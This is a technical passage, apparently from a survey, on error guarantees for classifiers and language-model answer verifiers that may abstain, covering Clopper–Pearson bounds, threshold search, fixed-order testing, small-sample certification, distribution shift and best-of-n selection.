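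The refused questions were harder. On MATH, the majority answer was right for 65% of them, compared with 82.5% of those BARS answered. But 80 questions are too few to establish the gain in accuracy, and Liu and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap on both collections. Refusing also isn't necessary to save samples. The rule in the last row of the table, which stops after three identical answers in a row, answered every question with fewer samples than BARS and matched the accuracy of 16 samples on both collections.

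## Choosing when to answer: error guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

BARS samples a model many times before it answers or refuses. Most selective classifiers run only once and answer if a confidence score reaches a threshold t. For an image classifier, the score may be the largest number the network assigns to any class. Lowering t gives more answers but usually more errors, so an operator wants the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate acceptable.

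### Selective error and coverage

Two numbers describe a selective classifier. Its coverage is the probability that an input's score reaches t. Its *selective error* is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

selective error = P(score ≥ t and answer wrong) / P(score ≥ t)

If the threshold t is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, the binomial test applies as it did earlier to accepted outputs. Given that N examples pass the threshold, the number E of wrong answers among them follows the binomial distribution Bin(N, R), where R is the selective error.

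N varies from sample to sample, but Chen and Li (2026) prove in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that the guarantee still holds. For every possible N, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound computed from E and N is too low with probability at most δ, so the same is true overall. If N is 0, there is no certificate.

The proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the score, so the certificates are valid even when the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In that case, however, no threshold lowers the error.

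### When the data choose the threshold

Suppose the target error rate r* is 10%, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 34 errors in 400 answers. The observed rate of 8.5% is below the target, but a classifier with a true selective error of 10% would make 34 or fewer errors in 18% of samples. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one whose observed error is below the target makes a misleading result more likely, because the search favours thresholds whose observed error is low by chance.

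Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this goes wrong. In simulations with 200 labelled examples and a target error of r* = 5%, they chose the lowest threshold whose observed error was within the target. The error on 5,000 new examples exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how accurate the classifier was. On real scores from detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images, the same rule failed in up to 68% of random splits of the data.

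They compared this with a rule that treats each of the n sample scores as a candidate threshold, allots each a failure probability of δ/n, and computes Clopper–Pearson bounds. With δ = 0.1, that rule never exceeded the target error rate r* in the simulations, but it often returned no threshold. When the classifier was wrong on half of all inputs and r* was 10%, it abstained in every trial, while the uncorrected rule answered 27% of inputs and exceeded the target in 58% of trials.

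### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a search that tests only a few thresholds. It takes m labelled examples and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the examples by score and use the middle score as the first threshold.
2. Count the answers and errors at that threshold, and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound b on the selective error with share δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
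3. If b is below r*, move to the middle of the lower scores, which gives more answers. Otherwise move to the middle of the higher scores.
4. Continue halving the remaining range in this way. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound b.

With 25,000 examples, k is 15, so each test gets a fifteenth of the total failure probability instead of a 25,000th. The operator still has to compare the final b with r*, because the search can end on a threshold that has just failed.

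Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores. The *softmax response* is the largest class output. The other score measures how much the output varies when the network is run several times with random parts switched off. The softmax response did better on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, the network's top guess was wrong 10% of the time with the softmax response and more than 20% of the time with the other score.

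Their best-known result uses the easier "top-5" task, in which an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence for ResNet-50, a result they called unprecedented. On about 25,000 separate test images, the network answered 59.4% and got 1.9% of those wrong. An older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5% at the same error target.

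The published counts, however, don't support 99.9% confidence. On the labelled sample, ResNet-50 answered 59.4% of about 25,000 images and got 1.81% of those wrong, or roughly 269 errors in 14,850 answers. With a 0.001/15 share of the failure probability, the Clopper–Pearson bound for these counts is about 2.3%, but the paper's table gives 2.0%. If the true error were 2.0%, a sample with this few errors would occur about 5% of the time. The bound for the paper's first CIFAR-10 result is also too low, at 0.99% when the formula gives about 1.5%. The thresholds still worked well in practice, since the errors on the test images were all below the reported bounds.

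#### Does the union bound cover the search?

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the threshold at each step as fixed when only the first is independent of the labels. It gives each step a failure probability of at most δ/k and adds up the k steps, but the second step tests a low threshold if the first test passed and a high one if it failed. Placing a threshold at a fixed rank, such as the middle score, causes no real difficulty, because the examples above it are still independent draws from the inputs that score above it.

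Each of these two possible bounds can fail with probability up to δ/k, so we know only that the second step fails with probability at most 2δ/k. The third step has four possible thresholds, and the fifteenth has 16,384. Allowing δ/k for every possible threshold gives a total far above δ. The search may still fail rarely, because the results at neighbouring thresholds are strongly related, but a union bound over the steps doesn't prove that its failure probability is at most δ.

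We can repair the proof if the candidate thresholds form a fixed grid and the true selective error never falls as the threshold is lowered. Call a threshold bad if its true error exceeds r* and good otherwise. Every bad threshold then lies below every good one. If a good threshold fails its test, the search moves up and never tests a bad one again. So before the first bad threshold passes, every good threshold on the path must have passed and every bad one must have failed. Only one path fits this description, and it depends only on the true error rates, not on the sample. It contains at most k thresholds, so k shares of δ/k are enough to guarantee that any threshold that passes has an error of at most r*.

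Raising the threshold can increase selective error. If a classifier makes one kind of mistake with great confidence, a higher threshold removes correct answers and keeps those mistakes.

Later authors use stricter rules when the search depends on the data. Zhou and Wang divide δ among all the candidate thresholds, and Priye and colleagues state that their certificates do not cover candidates chosen adaptively. For the ImageNet counts above, dividing δ by 25,000 instead of 15 raises the bound only from about 2.3% to 2.5%. Another safe method is to search on one half of the examples, with any algorithm, and then test the chosen threshold once on the other half, using all of δ. CERTIFY's separate batches work the same way.

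### A fixed grid or a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds r*. Any method that controls the family-wise error rate then yields a set of certified thresholds, any of which the user may pick.

Their simplest method, which *I-CALM* also uses, tests each threshold in a grid of M at level δ/M, a Bonferroni correction. It needs no assumption about how the error changes with the threshold. The alternative is *fixed-sequence testing*, in which the user orders the thresholds before seeing the certification sample, tests them one at a time at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

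Here are both methods applied to 500 labelled examples, with r* = 10% and δ = 0.05. The p-value is P(Bin(N, 0.1) ≤ E).

| Threshold | Answers N | Errors E | Error rate | p-value | Grid, 0.01 each | Fixed order, 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.014 | fails | passes |
| 0.8 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.0056 | passes | passes |
| 0.7 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.0081 | passes | passes |
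| 0.6 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 0.029 | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | 400 | 34 | 8.5% | 0.18 | fails | fails, stop |

The grid certifies 0.8 and 0.7, so the operator chooses 0.7 and the classifier answers 40% of the examples. The fixed order reaches 0.6, where the classifier answers 60%. Holm's procedure would add 0.9 to the grid's list but not 0.6, which it would test at 0.025. The binary search tests 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.7 again, each with a share of 0.0167, and ends at 0.7.

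#### Why a fixed order needs no division

The first bad threshold in the chosen order depends only on that order and the true error rates, so it is fixed before sampling, though unknown. The procedure stops at the first failed test, so it can certify a bad threshold only if the test of the first bad one wrongly passes, which has probability at most δ. If no threshold is bad, no false certificate is possible.

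Errors in the other tests don't affect the guarantee. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also bases its proof on the first true null hypothesis. The proof doesn't require the error to rise steadily as the threshold falls, but it does require the user to stop at the first failed threshold. A user who skips a failed threshold and continues testing at the full δ has several separate chances of getting a false certificate.

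The order of the tests strongly affects what gets certified. Starting with the highest threshold can leave nothing certified, even though errors are rarest there. Suppose we add a threshold of 0.95 to the top of the table, and it gives 25 answers with no errors. The p-value is 0.9²⁵ = 0.072, so the first test fails and the procedure certifies nothing. The grid, now with six thresholds and shares of 0.0083, still certifies 0.8 and 0.7.

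Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, each with an equal share of δ. Starting at both 0.95 and 0.8, with 0.025 each, would certify 0.8 and 0.7 here. In a more general version, every threshold starts with its own share of δ, and when a threshold passes, its share moves to other thresholds the user chose in advance. The fixed order is the special case in which the first threshold starts with all of δ.

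*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea to choosing the length of a recommendation list. It starts with short lists, which are likely to contain few bad items, and lengthens them until a test fails.

### Predicting whether a certificate will be issued

Before paying for labels, an operator may want to know the probability of getting a certificate. Priye and colleagues' formula for the issue rate gives this probability for a given number of answers and an assumed true error rate. Across 432 simulated settings, its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.07 percentage points.

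If the true selective error at the table's threshold of 0.6 is 6.7%, a test with 300 answers and the whole of δ allows up to 21 errors and passes 65% of the time. With the grid's share of δ, which is 0.01, the test allows up to 18 errors and passes 38% of the time.

Fixed-order testing must also pass the earlier thresholds to get that far. At 0.9, the test allows only one error in 60 answers, and if the true error is 1.7%, it passes 74% of the time. At 0.8, it passes 89% of the time if the true error is 3.3%. An operator who cares mainly about coverage would do better to skip 0.9 and start at 0.8, provided they base this decision on earlier data and not on the certification sample.

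The number of answers also varies from sample to sample, and using its average can be misleading. In a small example from Priye and colleagues, using the average gives a certified coverage of 50%, when the exact figure is 28%.

#### Which groups to certify together

Their main use for the formula is planning certificates for several groups of inputs, such as the different tools that a chatbot can call. These certificates combine both methods from the table. Each of J groups gets a share δ/J of the failure probability, and within a group the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, each at level δ/J. An operator with too few examples per group can use the formula to help choose which groups to merge.

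In simulations, the planner raised average certified coverage by 15.7 percentage points over making the merged groups similar in size when it was given the true error rates. A planner that estimated the rates from data gained only 0.5 points, because it selected groupings whose estimates were too good by chance. The uncorrected threshold search has the same bias, but here it reduces coverage without making any certificate false. When Priye and colleagues proposed groupings with one part of the planning data and chose among them with another, the gain rose to 6.0 points. However, the average advantage over putting the groups in random order and then balancing their sizes was only 2.1 points, and the median advantage was zero.

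Merging can also produce groups that a user wouldn't recognise, a drawback that the formula can't measure. In one collection of requests to a digital assistant, the researchers allowed merging only within the same kind of task, such as setting alarms. This lowered certified coverage by 17 to 25 points, but each certificate then referred to a recognisable group.

#### Certificates for mathematical answers

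Chen and Li show how much the issue rate depends on the classifier. They tested language models that had to answer mathematics questions within a fixed limit on output length. They scored each answer by averaging the improbability, under the model, of the most improbable tenth of its words or word fragments. The model submits an answer only if this score is low enough.

The experiments used a grid of ten cutoffs with δ = 0.1, so each test was allowed a failure probability of 0.01. With nine models, two length limits and four target error rates (10%, 15%, 20% and 30%), there were 72 possible certificates for each collection of questions. On DAPO, a collection related to the models' training questions, the procedure issued 49. On the harder Omni-MATH, it issued three, all at the 30% target.

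This is partly because a strict target requires many accepted answers (at least 44 for the 10% target, even if all are correct). The models were also wrong too often. With the shorter limit, the larger trained model submitted correct answers to 29.3% of the Omni-MATH questions and wrong answers to 30.3%. Certifying a low error rate requires a score that can pick out enough correct answers from such a mixture.

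Each attempt at a certificate has at most a 0.1 probability of producing a false one, and Chen and Li note that the guarantee doesn't cover several configurations jointly. The 72 attempts, which produced 49 certificates, could therefore yield up to 72 × 0.1 = 7.2 false ones on average. A company that advertised the best of the 72 results would again be choosing from the data.

### Wrong answers among all inputs

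Some guarantees for selective classifiers limit a different rate:

P(score ≥ t and answer wrong)

This is the numerator of the selective error, the share of *all* inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, including inputs on which it abstains in the total. It is easier to certify because every labelled example counts as a trial and every abstention counts as a success. It also can't rise when the threshold goes up, so testing thresholds in a fixed order from the highest down begins with easy tests.

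But a classifier that answers 10% of inputs and gets every one wrong still satisfies a 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all inputs. Chen and Li's main method controls the average of this rate, with a target of 6.5%. On Omni-MATH, it met the target by reducing the larger model's wrong answers from 30.3% of questions to 5.8%. Correct answers fell to 16.7% of questions, and 26% of the submitted answers were still wrong.

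Basu's *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of rate to compare nine ways of computing the bound. It applies them to a digital assistant that reuses a stored response when a classifier identifies the request with high confidence, and otherwise calls a more expensive language model. The main experiment uses 100 thresholds and 549 labelled requests from the MASSIVE dataset, with r* = 10% and δ = 0.1.

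With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the thresholds, the certified classifier answered 73.8% of test requests. Testing in a fixed order raised this to 94.0%, and using Clopper–Pearson bounds as well raised it to 100%. Basu calls the fixed order the largest single improvement, but the choice of bound matters at least as much. These are the numbers of errors that each combination tolerates among the 549 examples:

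| | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100, share 0.001 | 11 | 33 |
| Fixed order, whole 0.1 | 29 | 45 |

A Clopper–Pearson bound that pays for all 100 thresholds therefore tolerates more errors than a Hoeffding bound that pays for only one.

Basu's results give mixed support to the further claim that a bound based on betting is the tightest of those that use no outside data. On MASSIVE, betting gave lower coverage than Clopper–Pearson, with 96.0% against 100% at the 10% target and 6.0% against 48.5% at the 1% target. Betting did better on the small NyayaBench collection, with 41.1% against 32.9% at the 20% target. Two further collections in the comparison have simulated confidence scores, so they provide little evidence about real classifiers.

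Basu's new method starts the betting with an error estimate from another, larger collection. The bound stays valid even if that collection is misleading, because no strategy fixed in advance makes money on average in a fair game. With 134 labelled examples from NyayaBench and a target of 5%, using this estimate raised coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%. It did not change coverage at the other targets.

The low coverage on NyayaBench also shows how weak this kind of guarantee can be. At the 10% target, the best methods answered 18.5% of requests, so more than half of those answers could be wrong without exceeding the target. At the 20% target, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound certified a classifier that answered only 14.4% of requests and would have met the target even if every answer had been wrong.

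### When later inputs differ from the sample

All these guarantees assume that future inputs will have the same mixture as the labelled sample. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different error rates, certified a threshold on three groups and used it on the other three. With r* = 10% and δ = 0.1, the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded its target in 27% of trials. It never exceeded the target when they mixed all six groups in both samples.

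In the experiment on AI-generated images, the failures were traced to three of the seven generators, whose images were especially hard to detect. With a target of 20%, the rule never failed if the new images included at most one of these three generators, and always failed if they included all three. Certifying each known group separately and using the strictest threshold mostly prevented failures in the simulation, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% at the 10% target. There is still no guarantee for a group that nobody has sampled.

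Priye and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the mixture of requests to a digital assistant. After they raised the share of requests that fit none of its categories to 30%, only 75% of its answers were correct, although the certificate had guaranteed at least 90%. Reweighting the old sample to match the new mixture raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests.

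### Refuting a claim about every threshold

*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which an auditor tries to refute a company's claim about its classifier. The company claims that the classifier can be set up, using some rule from a published list, to answer at least 90% of inputs with a selective error of at most 10%. The auditor must show that every rule on the list fails, because otherwise the company could point to another one.

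The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of rules. If the company's claim is true, at least one rule on the list meets the standard, and that rule doesn't depend on the auditor's sample. The auditor refutes the claim only if the tests reject every rule, including this one, and the probability of wrongly rejecting it is at most δ. (Cieślak and Czyżewski split δ equally between a bound on the rule's coverage and a bound on its error.) The same argument lets a joint certificate use the whole of δ for each of its tests.

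A longer list still makes the auditor's work harder. Cieślak and Czyżewski study rules that accept up to K separate ranges of the score. Let c be the coverage that the company promises, and suppose that every rule with about that coverage misses the error target by at least a margin g. For large K and small g, the number of labelled examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

K · (1 − c) / (c · g²)

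The number grows in proportion to K because the auditor can refute the claim only if the best-looking rule fails, and on a long list some rule will look good by luck. A high promised coverage limits this effect, since the rules can then differ only in which few inputs they refuse. In simulations with K = 4, the increase due to the longer list was 4.4 times smaller at 90% coverage than at 50%.

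## Verifiers of language-model reasoning with few labelled examples

Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 25,000 labelled images for choosing a threshold. When an expert must read several steps of reasoning to produce each label, an operator may have fewer than 200 labelled examples. Balaji studies what certificates can achieve with so few.

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a *trace*, before it answers a mathematics problem. A *verifier* scores each trace, whereas BARS judged an answer by how often the model repeated it. The system accepts without further checks any trace that scores above a threshold. The certificate should guarantee that at most a fraction r* of the accepted traces end in a wrong answer.

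### Seven models and five scores

Balaji tested seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, where they solved between 33% and 91% of the problems. There were five scores, each a simple classifier trained to predict whether a trace is correct. The main comparisons use three of them:

- *Confidence* uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words.
- The *J-lens* score translates the model's internal states into words and tracks how these change from one step to the next.
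- The *probe* reads the internal values directly, so a human can't easily tell what it responds to.

The other two are a simpler version of the J-lens and a score based on the meaning of the written steps.

For each model, Balaji used 30% of the problems to train the scores, 40% for certification at δ = 0.10, and 30% for testing. That left only 67 to 158 problems for certification. Balaji repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different splits. The full study used about 37,000 traces, most of them for later experiments on other tasks and on repeated sampling.

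Each certificate uses one randomly chosen trace per problem, because the binomial test needs independent trials and traces for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured the effect of ignoring this kind of dependence. A language model read 13,859 items, such as prices, from 800 receipts. Errors on the same receipt were correlated, so the items carried only about half as much information as independent ones. A certificate that treated the items as independent covered 17.1% of them, and correcting for the clustering reduced this to 14.0%.

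Gurram also shows why the scores need to be trained on different problems from those used to set the threshold. When a flexible score was trained on the same problems, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 95% of random splits.

### The smallest sample that can certify a target

Balaji's standard procedure is a grid test that sets up to G = 20 thresholds at fixed ranks among the labelled traces' scores and gives each threshold a share δ/G of the failure probability δ.

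The best result a threshold can have is m accepted traces with no errors. As in the earlier calculation for trials without a failure, the test then passes only if (1 − r*)ᵐ ≤ δ/G, which gives

m ≥ log(G/δ) / (−log(1 − r*))

For r* = 0.10, δ = 0.10 and G = 20, this is 5.30/0.105 = 50.3, so the procedure needs at least 51 accepted traces without an error. It would need 22 with a single threshold and the whole of δ, so dividing δ among the thresholds adds 29 traces.

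| Target error rate | 1 threshold | 10 thresholds | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 104 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 51 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| 30% | 7 | 13 | 15 |

Chen and Li derive the same formula independently. Testing 20 thresholds instead of 1 multiplies the minimum sample size by about 2.3 at every target. That increase is modest when each new sample only requires another run of a network, but when labelled examples are scarce it can make any certificate impossible.

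The table counts only accepted traces, so a verifier that accepts a quarter of all traces needs about 204 labelled problems to get 51 accepted traces. The minimum also assumes that every accepted trace is correct. If one in 20 is wrong, certifying a 10% error rate takes about 195 accepted traces, more than any of Balaji's certification samples contained.

The most accurate models can be the hardest to certify. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of the problems wrong, so around seven of its 74 certification problems had wrong answers. To certify a 9% error rate, the procedure must accept at least 58 traces, none with a wrong answer. Ranking traces at random would achieve this about six times in a million. The real scores were only slightly better than random on this model, and certificates were issued at most about 5% of the time.

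A certificate needs still more labelled examples if the operator may stop at any sample size. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) certifies different ways of using extra computation on GSM8K problems. In its bound, the quantity corresponding to log(G/δ) is 4.4, and validity at every sample size adds 13.0. The method would need 1,846 labelled examples for one model and 1,088 for another to get within a factor of two of the true error rate, but it had 659.

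### What the standard procedure certified

Balaji sets most targets relative to the model's own error rate. A target equal to that rate can in principle be met by accepting every trace. A target of three-quarters of the rate requires the verifier to do better than that, but for the weakest model it still allows about half of the accepted traces to be wrong.

At the three-quarters target, the issue rate averaged 10% over the 21 pairs of model and score, and coverage averaged 5%, counting each abstention as accepting nothing. At a fixed target of 5%, coverage was below 0.1% for every score. Four of the seven certification samples contained fewer than 104 traces, the minimum number that had to be accepted.

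A sharper confidence bound can't solve the problem. At the easier target, average coverage was 21% with the Clopper–Pearson bound, 16% with a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality, and 9% with a bound based on betting. Neither alternative did better than Clopper–Pearson for any of the 21 pairs.

A better score does increase coverage. At the easier target, the probe covered 1.8 times as many traces as confidence and 3.3 times as many as the J-lens. Coverage also depended more on the score than on the model's accuracy. Balaji measures a score by its *AUC*, the probability that a random correct trace outscores a random wrong one. Coverage was clearly higher for models whose scores had a higher AUC, but seven models are too few to show much about the effect of accuracy.

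The probe performs better but is less transparent. Balaji tried to reconstruct its score from 119 features that a human can interpret, and the reconstruction had an average AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the probe. The reconstruction could only add up weighted features, so a more complex one might do better.

#### An alternative that needs wrong answers

*Conformal selection* avoids testing thresholds. It compares each new trace with the n₀ wrong traces in the labelled sample:

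p-value = (1 + number of wrong traces that score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1)

The method then accepts traces with small p-values, using a rule that limits the expected share of wrong traces among those accepted. But no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of labelled wrong traces. With 25 labelled wrong traces and a 10% limit on the expected share, the method must therefore accept at least 38.5% of the new traces or none at all.

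This penalizes accurate models because they produce few wrong traces. For Qwen3-8B, the method would have had to accept 79 traces, but the test set had only 55. On average across the models and scores, the method accepted no traces in 74% of repetitions.

#### How far the experiments reach

*Certified by Abstention* is a preprint by a single author, and no reply or independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The code and data are public, and a laptop can regenerate all the results in a little over an hour.

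The experiments have several limitations, none of which affects the proofs. The models are small, and every certificate comes from GSM8K with one style of prompt. Computers can grade GSM8K automatically, so it is only a stand-in for tasks where labels are expensive. The most accurate model's training problems contained only 4 to 12 wrong traces, so its scores might improve with more data. The 1,000 repetitions reuse the same problems, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with new ones.

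### How often is an issued certificate false?

Let P be the issue rate. Since δ limits the probability that a certificate is both issued and false, the false share among issued certificates is

P(false given issued) = P(issued and false) / P ≤ δ/P

Suppose 1,000 operators each draw their own sample and use δ = 0.10. The guarantee allows up to 100 false certificates on average. If 500 operators receive a certificate, up to 20% of the certificates may be false. If only 100 receive one, all of them may be false. When the issue rate P is 10% or lower, the bound δ/P is at least 1, so it doesn't limit the share of certificates that are false. With the standard procedure and the three-quarters target, 15 of Balaji's 21 pairs were in this range.

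The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. A procedure could ignore the data, certify with probability δ that accepting everything meets the target, and otherwise abstain. If the model's error rate is above the target, every certificate this procedure issues is false, but the procedure is still valid because it issues one with probability exactly δ.

This is consistent with validity, because validity is defined so that every abstention is a success. An operator who holds a certificate knows that the procedure didn't abstain, so those successes no longer count. The operator wants to know what share of issued certificates are false, which is a different probability.

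No procedure can control the share of issued certificates that are false for every verifier, unless it never issues any. Suppose a verifier's true error rate is slightly above r* at every threshold. Any certificate issued for it is false, so the share is 100%. To say how likely an issued certificate is to be true, we would need to know how often verifiers of this kind meet their targets.

#### A simulation with known error rates

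Real test sets are too small to show whether an individual certificate is false. Balaji therefore drew simulated scores from two normal distributions, one for correct traces and one for wrong traces, so that the true error rate at each threshold was known. Each row below summarises 20,000 simulated samples.

| Model's error rate | AUC | Labelled problems | Target | Certificates issued | False, among all samples | False, among issued |
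|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 8.9% | 0.19% | 2.1% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 11.8% | 0.20% | 1.7% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.75% | 1.9% | 0.27% | 14.8% |

The procedure issued a false certificate in at most 0.3% of samples, far less than the permitted 10%. But in the sixth row, 69% of the issued certificates were false. In an eighth setting, only two of the 20,000 samples produced a certificate, and both were false.

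The sixth row shows why. A target of 11% requires at least 46 accepted traces without an error, which is 59% of the 78 labelled traces. In this simulation, the true error rate of the best-scoring 59% of traces is also about 11%. The procedure can therefore certify only sets of traces whose true error rate is close to or above the target, and only when the labelled traces in the set happen to contain no errors.

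Most of the false certificates were only slightly wrong. In the seven settings in the table, the true error rate in a typical false certificate was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, or about 12% for a target of 11%. The 90th percentile of this relative excess ranged from 13% to 28% across those settings. The two false certificates in the eighth setting were much worse, with error rates 54% and 63% above the target.

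The second row shows that a low issue rate alone doesn't make certificates unreliable. Only 2.1% of the certificates there were false, even though the issue rate is below δ, which puts the bound δ/P above 1 and makes it uninformative. Balaji recommends publishing the issue rate next to the coverage, since readers can't tell from average coverage alone when the guarantee has become uninformative.

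### A fixed-order test that starts at the minimum

Dividing δ accounts for more than half of the minimum sample size, so Balaji's remedy is to test thresholds in a fixed order, using the whole of δ for each test. If the order began with the strictest threshold, the procedure would stop at the first test for any target below 23%, because that test would include only nine traces in Balaji's grid.

The new procedure, FS-floor, skips the thresholds that can't pass:

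1. Use the training problems to set 50 thresholds that accept roughly 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 100% of traces.
2. Calculate the minimum number of accepted traces for a single test with the whole of δ, which is 22 for a 10% target.
3. Start at the first threshold expected to accept at least c times that number, where c is a constant between 1 and 4.
4. Test each threshold from there downwards at level δ. Stop at the first failure and return the last threshold that passed, or abstain if none did.

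The thresholds, their order and the starting point are fixed before anyone looks at the certification sample, so the earlier proof for fixed-order testing applies.

The constant c matters because starting exactly at the minimum leaves no room for an error. The table shows this for a target of 10% and a true error rate of 5%.

| Accepted traces | Errors allowed with δ/20 | Chance of passing | Errors allowed with all of δ | Chance of passing |
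|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | cannot pass | 0% | 0 | 32% |
| 51 | 0 | 7% | 1 | 27% |
| 66 | 0 | 3% | 3 | 58% |

With c = 1, FS-floor had lower average coverage than the standard procedure at the easier target (13% against 21%). Balaji therefore chooses c by simulation for each model, score and target, using only the training problems and the planned sample size. A bad choice of c can reduce coverage but can't make the certificate invalid.

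With c chosen this way, FS-floor covered more traces than the standard procedure for all 21 pairs at each of the three relative targets:

| Target, relative to the model's error rate | Standard: issue rate | Standard: coverage | FS-floor: issue rate | FS-floor: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 21% | 50% | 39% |
| Three-quarters | 10% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Half | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

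FS-floor issues a certificate exactly when its first test passes, so at the three-quarters target, testing only the first threshold with all of δ gives the full issue rate of 28%. That test alone covers 10% of traces, and testing lower thresholds as well raises coverage to 16%. Reducing the standard procedure's grid from 20 thresholds to 5 would raise its coverage only from 5% to 7%.

A higher issue rate also lowers the bound δ/P. The issue rate was at most δ for 4 pairs, down from 15. But FS-floor uses much more of its failure budget, so it doesn't make every issued certificate more trustworthy. The share of issued certificates that were false fell from 52% to about 18% in the fourth row of the simulation table, but rose from 0.3% to about 6% in the first row, where the standard procedure already worked well. Both procedures remain valid, since FS-floor issued false certificates in at most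 5.5% of all samples.

The simulation used to choose c also predicts the issue rate before anyone collects labels. At the three-quarters target, its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points, a large error relative to the average issue rate of 28%, but they ranked the 21 pairs fairly well.

Simulations suggest that, for a model that is wrong 16% of the time and a target error rate of 12%, a score with an AUC of 0.76 gets a certificate in most samples of about 200 labelled problems and covers half of the traces with about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems aren't enough to cover half.

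### Using the verifier on a new task

A certificate from GSM8K assumes that later problems resemble those in GSM8K. To see what happens when they don't, Balaji applied each score and its threshold, unchanged, to the same model's answers on benchmarks of science, common sense and logic. The target was the model's error rate on GSM8K.

In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the model's error rate on the new task exceeded the target. The error rate among accepted traces also exceeded the target in 40 of these 45 cases, but in none of the other 27. In the worst case, the target was 34% and OLMo-3-7B got 63% of the logic problems wrong. The probe accepted about a third of its traces, and 62% of those were wrong.

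This split arose because the scores had become nearly useless for telling correct traces from incorrect ones. On the new tasks, the error rate among accepted traces was typically 94% of the rate among all traces, so whether the target held depended almost entirely on the difficulty of the task.

Chen and Li found that thresholds transferred poorly even between two collections of mathematics questions. They chose a threshold on DAPO to limit wrong answers to 6.5%. With that threshold, their smaller model submitted every valid answer to the Omni-MATH questions, and 9.8% or 12.8% of questions got a wrong answer, depending on the length limit. New thresholds based on 300 labelled Omni-MATH questions lowered these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

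New labels can also show that no useful threshold remains. Priye and colleagues simulated a change in which a digital assistant received the same requests but got more of them wrong. Monitoring the requests can't detect such a change. After a moderate change, new labels restored the required accuracy, but coverage fell by about half. After a change twice as large, the procedure abstained entirely.

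One could instead renew the certificate continually. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, label a random sample of recent inputs and compute an upper bound on the recent error rate, using a method that allows repeated checks. If the bound exceeds the target, the system stops answering and hands its cases to a human or another fallback until someone repairs it. They report almost no violations in tests on image data and simulated data. But labels arrive late, so after a sudden change the system can make many errors before the bound rises. The approach also needs a steady supply of labels, which are scarce in the setting Balaji studies.

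### Selecting traces by their score

Operators often use a verifier to choose among answers as well as to accept or reject them. In *best-of-n* selection, the model generates n traces for a problem and the system keeps the one with the highest verifier score. This changes the data even if the problems stay the same, because the selection favours wrong traces that happen to score highly.

Balaji tested this on two models with up to 32 traces per problem. The thresholds came from ordinary, unselected traces. The table covers the cases where the procedure issued a certificate, and gives the error rate among accepted traces divided by the target.

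| Model | Score | 1 trace | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Probe | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Confidence | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Confidence | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The first row has a target of about 10%, so roughly 15% of the accepted traces were wrong after selection from 32. However, certificates were issued at rates of only 3% to 14%, and these ratios are based on few certificates.

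The low issue rates also hid the problem. Over all repetitions, including abstentions, the error rate on the test problems exceeded the target at most 5.6% of the time. This is below δ = 10%, so an auditor who checked only this figure would miss that the guarantee no longer applied.

Selecting from more traces can also make the answers worse. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's choice was most accurate with two traces per problem and about three percentage points less accurate with 32. For Qwen3.5-4B, it kept improving as the number of traces grew, but the preprint's text and table disagree on whether the improvement was 7.7 or 3.8 points.

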